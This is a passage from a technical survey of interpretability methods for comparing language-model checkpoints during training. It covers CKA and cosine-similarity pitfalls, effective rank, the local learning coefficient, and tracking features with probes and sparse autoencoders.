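The first input moved from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The dot product is $-1 + 1 = 0$, so the cosine similarity is 0, as it is for the other three inputs. But the distances and angles between the inputs have not changed. The numerator of the CKA formula is 32 and the denominator is $\sqrt{32} \times \sqrt{32} = 32$, so CKA is exactly 1. The two checkpoints would therefore look completely different in a cosine similarity heatmap and identical in a CKA heatmap.

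Here are the scores for that change and three others, each starting from the same square:

| Change between the checkpoints | Average cosine | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation turns by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The first number in every activation triples | 0.89 | 1 | 0.78 |
| The first number in every activation goes up by 3 | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring inputs trade places | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

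Only in the last row does the model change which inputs it treats as neighbours, and there all three scores fall.

The scores measure different kinds of similarity. Cosine similarity shows whether the same input still produces an activation pointing in the same direction. This matters for reusing a probe or a safety monitor from an earlier checkpoint, which would stop working if the activations turned by 90 degrees. CKA shows whether the model still arranges the inputs in the same way relative to one another. SVCCA shows whether the main directions at one checkpoint are linear mixtures of those at the other, regardless of their sizes.

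A complete change of direction is plausible. Ge and colleagues made a checkpoint-by-checkpoint grid of feature directions in a Pythia model and found that directions from before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. A CKA heatmap of the same activations would help a lot in explaining how OLMo keeps changing after 33 billion tokens. If the heatmap stayed bright, most of the continuing change would be rotation or a shift common to all the inputs. If it also faded, the model would be changing how it arranges the sentences relative to one another.

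### Comparing everything with one checkpoint

A full heatmap of 154 checkpoints needs thousands of comparisons, so many researchers compute only one row. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), for example, computes the CKA between the pretrained model and each fine-tuning checkpoint and interprets a falling score as drift.

A falling score means that the model is moving away from the reference, but a level score is ambiguous. The model may have stopped changing, or it may still be changing while staying equally far from the reference. Suppose one checkpoint's activations have turned 60 degrees clockwise from the reference and another's have turned 60 degrees anticlockwise. Both have a cosine of 0.5 with the reference, but their cosine with each other is −0.5. The full heatmap would show this difference because it compares every pair of checkpoints, while a single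 row only compares each checkpoint with the reference.

Seeing the same pattern against two references makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one, although it doesn't replace comparing the checkpoints directly. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) compared checkpoints from the mid-training of an OLMo 2 model with the last pretraining checkpoint and with an artificial arrangement in which all words are equally far apart. They used a score based on how the activations cluster, rather than cosine similarity or CKA. Against both references, the scores varied early in mid-training and converged as the learning rate fell to zero.

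Raghu and colleagues compared every layer of the final model with every layer of each earlier checkpoint, producing one layer-by-layer grid per checkpoint. In two image classifiers, the layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, apart from the very top ones. They then tested whether training could stop updating the lower layers early. Networks trained this way took less computation to train and seemed to generalise slightly better. This is good evidence that the lower layers need less training, and it's unusual for a heatmap to be followed up with such a test.

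### When a few inputs decide the score

CKA has a weakness that is easier to see in a longer version of its formula:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \,(u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

The $u$'s are principal components, the main patterns of variation across the inputs, each scaled to length 1. Each $\lambda$ is the variance its component accounts for. A pattern with ten times the variance of another at both checkpoints gets a hundred times the weight. If one pattern accounts for nearly all the variance, CKA measures almost only that pattern.

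A single input can create such a pattern. If 1,000 inputs each have two unrelated random activations of 100 numbers, one for each checkpoint, CKA is about 0.09. Multiplying one input's activations by 30 at both checkpoints raises CKA to about 0.97, although the other 999 inputs' activations are still unrelated between checkpoints.

Earlier work compared the layers of a single image classifier with one another and found large bright blocks in the heatmaps of very deep or wide networks, as if dozens of consecutive layers were doing the same thing. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed.

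They then removed the most dominant 10% of images and recomputed the grids. The blocks vanished in all three networks they checked, and in one, removing 1% was enough. The blocks also depended on which images they used for the measurement. Slightly different photos gave much the same grid, but medical images gave a very different one.

The most relevant result for checkpoints comes from a network followed over 300 epochs. Its layer-by-layer grid hardly changed after epoch 20, but its activations still differed greatly from those of the final model, especially in the first half of training, and different images dominated at different times. The grid showed that the layers resembled one another at each epoch, but not that what they had in common kept changing. Someone looking only at the grids would wrongly conclude that the internal structure was finished by epoch 20.

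Comparisons between seeds need the same caution. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that layer-by-layer CKA grids from language models trained with three seeds correlated above 0.99. This is evidence that the seeds produce the same pattern of resemblance between layers, and the paper concludes no more than that. The models could still represent text differently, since Nguyen and colleagues' networks had similar-looking blocks even though the activations inside them differed greatly from seed to seed.

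Unusual inputs can also lower the score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving some of a set of activations, or even just one, far enough in one direction can bring CKA close to zero. They tested this on a small classifier's activations for 10,000 images, moving some of the activations in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards 0, yet the same linear classifier could still sort the images with over 90% accuracy from either set of activations.

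Davari and colleagues then retrained the classifier to produce CKA grids of their choice and keep its outputs the same. They got grids that looked like a Christmas tree, a sword and a carrot, while accuracy, which started at 85.9%, never fell below 85.3%. Ordinary training wouldn't produce these grids by accident, and Davari and colleagues say the changes they studied may never occur in many applications. A single outlier also had to move very far to have much effect. I think their experiments prove that a CKA grid doesn't determine how well a network works, but they aren't a reason to distrust every grid.

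High scores also need a baseline. Davari and colleagues compared a trained image classifier with an untrained one and found high CKA in the early layers, although the filters in those layers looked nothing alike. Similar inputs tend to stay close together in almost any network, which raises the CKA score. In a checkpoint heatmap, a bright cell between step 0 and a later step may therefore reflect similarities among the input texts more than anything the model has kept from step 0.

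### Too few inputs

The random activations in the example above scored 0.09 when they should have scored 0. The ordinary CKA formula is biased upward, and the bias grows as activations get wider or inputs get fewer. For random activations of width $d$ on $n$ inputs, the score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 500 sentences and a width of 2,048, two unrelated checkpoints would score about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can still make checkpoints look more similar on a heatmap than they are.

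*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to the activations, or shuffling how the inputs were paired, raised ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA, which leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, did not have this problem. Another approach is to shuffle the inputs many times to measure the score that arises by chance, then correct for it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that this gave nearly the same results as debiased CKA.

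*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased estimate of CKA can be far too low when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. This matters more for brain recordings than for language models, where researchers can record every neuron. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimate of CKA can be unbiased in every case, and proposes a distance to use instead.

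Correcting the bias also doesn't remove the effect of dominant inputs. Nguyen and colleagues were already using a bias-corrected form of CKA when they found that a few images produced the blocks.

### Colours, rows and columns

Colour limits are the simplest way a heatmap can mislead even when every number is right. If the scores run from 0.90 to 1 and the software fits the colours to that range, 0.90 gets the darkest colour and looks like a complete break between checkpoints. With limits of 0 and 1, the same heatmap would be almost uniform. Bayazit and colleagues fixed their limits at 0 and 1 and explained that none of their average similarities was negative. That check matters because cosine similarity and debiased CKA can both be negative, and a scale that starts at 0 would hide negative values.

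Rescaling the rows of a measure-by-step grid causes a similar problem. Ge and colleagues rescaled each feature's row so that its highest value was 1, because they wanted to show when each feature peaked. But a feature that grew from 0.01 to 0.02 then gets the same colours as one that grew from 1 to 2, so comparing cells down a column no longer shows which feature was stronger. A strip beside the grid showing each row's original maximum would restore that information.

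Column spacing is probably the easiest thing to miss. Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000 of 143,000. If every column has the same width, the first 7% of training takes up 62% of the heatmap's width. They had good reason to sample early training more densely, since much of the change happens then, but with equal-width columns this stretches early events and squeezes late ones.

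In a similarity heatmap, uneven spacing can create a boundary from nothing. Imagine a model that drifts at a perfectly steady rate, with checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 50,000, 51,000 and 52,000. The first three will look alike and so will the last three, with a sharp edge between them. The edge marks the gap in the checkpoints. (Logarithmic step axes raise related problems for curves that seem to jump.)

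The spacing of checkpoints also affects summary numbers. Ge and colleagues report that most features that formed during training lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and stayed to the end would be in 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, although it was there for 99% of training. A feature that was there from the start and disappeared just before step 10,000 would be in 20 of them, or 62%.

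### Smooth patterns from random movement

Researchers sometimes plot checkpoints as a path instead of a grid. They treat each checkpoint's weights as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the points vary most, and plot the points along those directions. The points often form a smooth curve with a clear turn, which looks as if the model changed direction during training.

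*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that a random walk, in which each step's direction is independent of the steps before, gives the same sort of picture. The paper proved that in a long walk with very many dimensions, the $k$-th principal component accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. The first component therefore accounts for about 61% and the first two together for about 76%, so a high share in two dimensions is not evidence that the movement was simple.

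The path is also predictable. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola whose turning point always falls halfway through the walk, even though nothing about the walk changes there.

They then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 150,000 steps and plotted its weights. The curves were almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of the variance, particularly near the end. This difference suggests that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction for long stretches of training. The smoothness and the turn are not evidence about training, because a random walk produces them too.

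A random walk also produces a familiar-looking similarity heatmap. In many dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the positions after $s$ steps and after $t$ steps (with $s$ the smaller) overlap only in the $s$ steps they share. If the walk starts at zero, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s}\,\sqrt{t}} = \sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}$$

In a random walk, the similarity between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is 0.71, but between steps 10,000 and 11,000, also 1,000 steps apart, it is 0.95. The heatmap would show rapid early change and then a large bright region, much like the heatmap of a model that learns quickly and then consolidates. Training isn't a random walk, but because a random walk can produce the same pattern, the colours alone are weak evidence of consolidation. The Pythia result is more convincing because accuracy, measured separately, rose over the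 same stretch.

### What the caption should state

A reader can guard against most of these mistakes if the caption gives the following:

- **The score.** The name and formula, whether the activations were centred, and any bias correction. Bayazit and colleagues call their measure a correlation in one place and cosine similarity in another. The two differ, because a correlation subtracts averages first.
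- **The activations.** The layer, the token position, and whether the researcher averaged the scores or averaged the activations before scoring them.
- **The inputs.** What they were, how many there were compared with the width of the activations, and whether removing the most extreme ones changes the picture.
- **The colours.** The limits, and any rescaling of rows.
- **The columns.** The exact step of each checkpoint, with the gaps marked if the columns have equal widths.
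- **The baseline.** The score for shuffled inputs or for an untrained model.

A complete caption for a similarity heatmap might read: "Average cosine similarity, without centring, between layer-8 activations at the last token of each of 4,000 sentences. Columns are equally wide, but the checkpoints are unevenly spaced; the axis shows their training steps. Colours run from 0 to 1. Shuffled inputs give 0.31." Publishing the numbers behind the grid is better still, because other researchers can redraw it with different colours and with columns spaced by training step.

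## What do single-number summaries of the whole network measure?

A similarity score requires two checkpoints, but some measures summarize each checkpoint as a single number. Researchers can plot that number over training and look for places where the curve changes direction. The two most developed measures are effective rank, which is computed from activations, and the local learning coefficient, which is computed from the loss around the current weights. Simple statistics such as weight norms require much less compute.

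### Effective rank

If a model's residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide, its activations could vary in 2,048 independent directions. In practice they vary far more along some directions than others, and effective rank estimates the number of directions in which they vary substantially.

The usual version is called RankMe. The researcher runs a set of texts through the checkpoint, stacks the activations into a matrix and computes its singular values, which give the amount of spread along each direction. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that add up to 1. Then

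$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. Four equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.386, and $e^{1.386}$ is 4.0. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.168, and $e^{0.168}$ is about 1.2. The ordinary rank of a matrix would be 4 in both cases, because it counts every direction with any spread.

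Some researchers instead use shares of the variance, and variances are proportional to the squares of the singular values. If a set of activations has variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the variance version of RankMe gives 1.2 and the singular-value version gives 2.2.

The spectral decay exponent is a related measure of how quickly the variances fall when sorted from largest to smallest. In language models they roughly follow a power law, in which the $i$-th variance is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ is the exponent. With $\alpha = 1$ the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. A higher exponent therefore usually goes with a lower effective rank. Unlike RankMe, which can't exceed the width of the activations, the exponent doesn't depend on width, so it is easier to compare between models of different sizes.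 But it measures only the average slope, so it doesn't reflect any bumps in the spectrum.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed both measures for checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models, using the variance version of RankMe. They took the last layer's activation at the last token of each of 15,000 texts. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went down, up and down again:

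1. During the learning-rate warmup it fell quickly. The models' outputs at this point were repetitive and ignored the context.
2. It then grew by a factor of two to three.
3. Finally it shrank again as variance became concentrated in the main directions.

They call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The names describe only the shape of the curve, since training minimises the loss, with no target for entropy. The pattern held across layers and model sizes, although the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model may have gone through further rises and falls late in training.

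To connect the phases to ability, Li and colleagues compared each Pythia model's probabilities with those from a lookup table of the training text. The table finds the longest run of recent tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it. In 89% of cases that run was five tokens or fewer, so agreement with the table mostly reflects memorised short phrases. Agreement rose during the second phase, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose through the second and third phases, while accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, rose mostly in the third. Li and colleagues think TriviaQA depends on long-range context that the model learns in that phase. But the model might also learn rare facts late because it has to be trained on them several times.

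Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations of finished models and retested them on SciQ. The billion-parameter Pythia model normally scored 83.8%. It scored 84.9% without the ten directions of highest variance and 22.5%, which is about chance, with only those ten. They argue that this favors measures that use the whole spectrum. It also exposes a weakness in RankMe, which weights directions by their variance, because removing the ten directions that most influence RankMe did not lower accuracy on SciQ. The result seems at odds with the idea that models improve in the third phase because variance concentrates in the main directions.

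The explanation for why the phases occur has better support. All three also appeared in a very simple model trained to sort inputs into classes. Common classes separated first, then the space expanded as the model became more confident about them. The model learned rare classes last, reusing directions that were already dominant. The three phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, the space expanded and levelled off. Language models meet both conditions. Some tokens are much more common than others, and vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens while activations have only a few thousand dimensions.

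### Opposite effects in post-training

Li and colleagues then tracked the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through post-training. Effective rank rose during SFT and again during DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

They link the fall to less varied answers, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. On competition mathematics, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning beat the DPO model at $k = 16$ but lost to it at $k = 256$. It had become more reliable on problems it could solve, but it solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

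For SFT, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a series of OLMo 2 pretraining checkpoints on one dataset of conversations. Later checkpoints did better on held-out conversations from that dataset but worse on a different dataset. They had a higher effective rank, but they had also had more pretraining, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The reinforcement-learning result has a similar problem, because rank and variety fell in the same run and may have had a common cause. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

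### The local learning coefficient

Two models can reach the same loss in different ways. One might memorise its training data, which takes up a large share of its weights, while another finds a general rule that needs few weights (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*). The local learning coefficient (LLC) is meant to distinguish such models. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

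Suppose the weights $w^*$ are at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$, and call their total volume $V(\epsilon)$. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\ln 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the LLC. The last factor matters much less. Leaving it out, $\lambda$ is the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance halves.

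Here are the values for a model with two weights and its minimum at zero:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 |
| $100w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ unused | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | 1/2 |

In the first row, the settings within tolerance form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so halving the tolerance halves the area. In the second row, the loss is a hundred times steeper and the disc a hundred times smaller, but halving the tolerance still halves its area. The LLC therefore depends on how many directions the loss rises in and on the power of the rise, but not on the steepness. A direction where the loss grows with the square of the distance adds 1/2 to the LLC, one where it grows with the fourth power adds 1/4, and a flat one adds nothing. A low LLC means that many nearby settings work almost equally well.

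*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies the LLC to small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Both solutions have almost zero training loss, but the memorising one has the higher LLC. LLC estimates made during training tracked the onset of generalisation.

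### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers sample weights near the checkpoint and see how much worse they are:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell(w^*)$ is the checkpoint's loss and $\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]$ is the average loss of the sampled weights. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps, each combining a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise. The constant $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. Noise moves the weights less far in steep directions than in shallow ones, so steepness roughly cancels out, as the definition requires.

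Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this for a language model with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. At each checkpoint they ran 20 samplers for 200 steps each. The whole curve took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

### Dividing training into stages

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve, marked the plateaus where its slope was close to zero, and treated each plateau as a boundary between stages. They then searched for other measures that changed in each stage:

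| Stage | Steps | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | Removing information about token positions began to raise the loss, and the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token, and the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and the model got better at using earlier text |
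| 5 | After 17,000 | They found no significant changes |

The stages are fairly consistent between runs. All five seeds went through stages 1 to 4, though in three of them the last stage split further. Measures of ordinary curvature would not have been an adequate substitute for the LLC. In a second, smaller transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its input, they showed only one of the four boundaries in the LLC curve.

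The match with other changes is looser than it appears in the table. Attention to the previous token kept rising through stage 4, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to work together in stage 2. The stages are long, so many changes would fall inside some stage wherever the boundaries were. A harder test would be to draw four boundaries at random and count how many changes appear to match them. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against steps or their logarithm, and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. Researchers have matched boundaries to events only after training, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

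The idea that plateaus separate stages comes from Bayesian statistics. Given $n$ data points, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher. The simple solution wins until $0.01n$ exceeds $5 \ln n$, at about 4,200 data points, and then the preference switches. This suggests long stays at one solution with quick moves between them. But training isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy. The typical switch also raises the LLC, so the theory doesn't explain why it fell in stage 3.

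### One attention head at a time

An LLC for the whole model can't show which part changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured one attention head at a time by sampling only that head's weights and holding all the others fixed. They could also compute the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code.

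The study used the same sort of two-layer model. The curves for different attention heads began alike and then separated. Grouping the heads by the shape of their curves alone gave the same groups as sorting them by what they do, such as attending to the previous token or continuing repeated sequences. In the second layer, heads with higher values had memorised more token sequences.

Two induction heads ended training with nearly identical ordinary scores, but one scored significantly higher than the other on code. Wang and colleagues ablated each head to see which predictions worsened most. Those predictions involved punctuation and special characters more often for the head with the higher code score. The ablations confirmed a difference between the heads that the ordinary score did not show.

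### How far to trust the estimates

The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one. The sampler may then find weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates when the sampler was pulled strongly enough towards the checkpoint, but they call why this works an open problem.

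The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too large, the estimate can diverge, and if they are too small, it doesn't settle. If the pull is too weak, the sampler moves away to a better solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler can produce a plausible but wrong result when its steps are too large. An alternative that adjusts the step size for each weight returned error values instead, which makes the problem obvious.

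Urdshals and colleagues studied larger models. They estimated the LLC for Pythia checkpoints with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher LLC were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Compression is a useful independent check on the estimates because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. The results are some evidence that the LLC measures complexity, but they don't test whether plateaus mark real stages.

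Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report less encouraging results in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which studies how a billion-parameter Pythia model closes nested brackets, using all 154 checkpoints. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the checkpoint's neighbourhood. Averaging over only the last 60 sampler steps, instead of all of them, nearly doubled the typical estimate. The ranking of heads and MLPs hardly changed, which suggests that rankings are safer to report than the estimates themselves.

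Ji and colleagues also used much smaller movements to measure the loss around each head and MLP, and compared the results with ablations. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in the damage from ablating it. The correlation was still 0.50 when they used the median damage across all components instead, so most of it came from a trend shared by the whole model.

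They also counted how many directions the loss constrains in each component, which is closer to what the LLC measures. Changes in this count were more specific to the component, but for the 26 components that handle brackets, their correlation with changes in ablation damage was only 0.09. These components became more important along directions that the loss already constrained. Similarly, changing the loss from $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ to $100w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ makes the weights matter more but leaves the LLC at 1.

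### Weight and activation statistics

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) plots weight norms and other simple statistics for Pythia models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The norms of the MLP weights rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined, though in the largest model they mostly levelled off. The largest activations in the residual stream also rose and then slowly shrank.

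The distribution of the weights also changed. It started out bell-shaped, but in many matrices it developed heavy tails, meaning that a few values were far larger than the rest. This happened within the first few thousand steps in the MLPs, and at around step 20,000 in the attention matrices that determine where the model attends and what it copies. The attention output matrices kept roughly their original distribution. Pooling all the weights into one distribution would obscure these differences in timing.

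Conjecture suggests that the norms declined because of weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. Larger weights in the model's rescaling layers could compensate for this. Conjecture also considered whether the learning-rate schedule caused the changes around step 20,000 but couldn't settle the question.

### Equal scores and changed scores

Equal scores are weak evidence that two checkpoints are alike. RankMe is 2.0 for two variance shares of 0.5 and also for one share of 0.86 and seven of 0.02, although these describe very different activations. Even checkpoints with identical shares can differ. Swapping every text's activation with that of another text would lower CKA but leave RankMe unchanged, because RankMe ignores which activation belongs to which text. Different models can also have the same LLC. A model that uses only $w_1$ and a model that uses only $w_2$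 both score 1/2 if the loss rises with the square of the weight.

A changed score can have many causes. The LLC fell in Cullen and colleagues' networks when they moved from memorising to a general rule. It fell in Hoogland and colleagues' language model as heads began attending to the previous token. In their regression model, it fell while many weights in the last rescaling layer shrank to zero and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. The researchers could distinguish the improvement in the first case from the decline in the last only by testing the models in other ways.

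## How can one feature be followed from checkpoint to checkpoint?

A fall in effective rank or in the LLC shows that something in the model changed, but not what. Researchers therefore try to follow single features through training, such as a direction in the activations that marks plural nouns. They want to know when a feature formed, whether it kept its meaning and when the model started to use it. This requires deciding which feature at step 20,000 is the same as a given feature at step 10,000, which is hard because a checkpoint doesn't include a list of its features, and the directions that represent them can turn during training.

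### Old probes on new checkpoints

An old probe stops working if the activations turn by 90 degrees, even though the model has lost no information. A smaller turn may do no harm. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second tracks something unrelated, such as sentence length relative to the average. A probe that reads only the first number is always right. After a turn of 30 degrees, its score is 0.87 times the plurality number minus 0.5 times the length number, so it only makes mistakes when the length number is more than about 1.7 from zero. Whether an old probe still works therefore depends on both how far the activations turn and what else they contain.

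This may be why the evidence is mixed. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. The information was still fully recoverable, and the old probes worked again after the activations were realigned. But in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts kept working when moved from a base model to models made from it by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

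*Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes trained on base models still worked after post-training at the tokens of the text in question, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, new probes also did worse at that position on at least one set of texts. Rotation can't explain that part of the drop, since a new probe can use any direction.

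Fitting a new probe whenever an old one fails takes little compute and distinguishes most of these cases. If the new probe works, the information has moved. If it also fails, the information is gone or has taken a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

### What links one checkpoint to the next

Researchers can follow a property they can label by training a new probe for it at every checkpoint, as van der Wal and colleagues did. The labels keep the target the same, so a part-of-speech probe tests for part of speech at every checkpoint. SAEs are trained without labels, so if researchers train a separate SAE at each checkpoint, feature 412 in one has no connection to feature 412 in the next.

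The available methods differ in what they hold fixed, and each has its own typical error:

| Method | What links the checkpoints | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed probe or dictionary | The direction | A feature that has rotated seems to vanish, and features the original checkpoint lacked never show up |
| A new probe at each checkpoint | The researcher's labels | It misses every property nobody thought to label |
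| A dictionary that starts from the previous one | The feature's number in the dictionary | A new feature that takes over an old number looks like an old feature that changed its meaning |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | The tokens that activate the feature | A failed match looks like one feature disappearing and another forming |
| A crosscoder | One shared list of features | A feature that was there all along looks new, or one feature splits into several |

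### Starting from the previous dictionary

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the third method, SAE-Track, in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. For a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they trained the first SAE from scratch on step-0 activations from 300 million tokens. Each later SAE started with the previous one's weights and needed activations from only 5 or 15 million tokens at its own checkpoint. Feature 412 usually keeps its number because the new SAE starts with the old feature 412 and only adjusts it.

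This method works if activations change little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step can move an activation by at most $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is a limit on the size of the gradient, and $L$ is a limit on how strongly activations respond to the weights. But most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound a thousand times larger. The theorem therefore explains the idea behind the method but doesn't guarantee that it works on real checkpoints.

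They then read the texts that most activated 256 randomly chosen features. Some features responded to a single token, such as "century", and were present from the start. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. At step 0, one feature was active on every sense of "firm", including firm threats and oil firms. By the end, it was active only when the word meant a company. The feature may have narrowed, or a new feature may have taken over its number. Xu and colleagues say strict tracking from the first checkpoint isn't feasible and offer the method as a tool for study.

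Their measure of how far a feature has formed avoids this ambiguity. For each feature in the final SAE, they took the 25 token positions that activated it most. At every checkpoint they measured how similar the activations at those positions were to one another, and subtracted the similarity of random positions:

$$M_i(t) = \text{sim}(\text{top 25 positions}) - \text{sim}(\text{random positions})$$

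For most features the curve rose smoothly. The curve can't show features that disappeared before the end, since the positions come from the final checkpoint. It can also dip for reasons unrelated to the features. Early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed the same way, so the similarity of random positions was close to 1. This forced $M_i$ towards zero regardless of the features.

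Many features' directions kept turning after their meaning had settled, and stopped only late in training. As a control, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure backwards, starting from the final SAE, and got much the same curves. The backward run also passes each SAE on to the next checkpoint, so it doesn't test whether doing this makes neighbouring SAEs look too similar. But that error would hide drift in the directions, so the drift they found is probably real.

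### Matching by firing pattern

A feature's firing pattern is the list of tokens that activate it and how strongly. It doesn't depend on the feature's direction, so it can link features even after a rotation. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used it in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained separate SAEs on four layers of two Pythia models (160 and 410 million parameters) at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they ran the same 20,000 tokens through both and correlated every feature's activations at one with every feature's at the other. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and kept pairs that correlated at 0.5 or more. A feature's life history is the chain of these pairs across checkpoints.

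Most chains were short. Stecher and colleagues call a feature a carrier if its chain was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, 37 carriers were present in the smaller model and 29 in the larger. About a third were already weakly active at step 0, before any training.

They report that features formed and disappeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. This rate should be interpreted with care, because imperfect matching produces some false births and deaths in every comparison, however many steps separate the checkpoints. Dividing these errors by 1,000 steps gives a much higher rate than dividing them by 40,000. The raw counts are better evidence of early change. If each token on which a newly formed feature was active counts as one birth, 84% of births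 in the smaller model occurred in the first 1,000 steps, even though only one comparison covers those steps and five cover the rest of training.

### What the lasting features do

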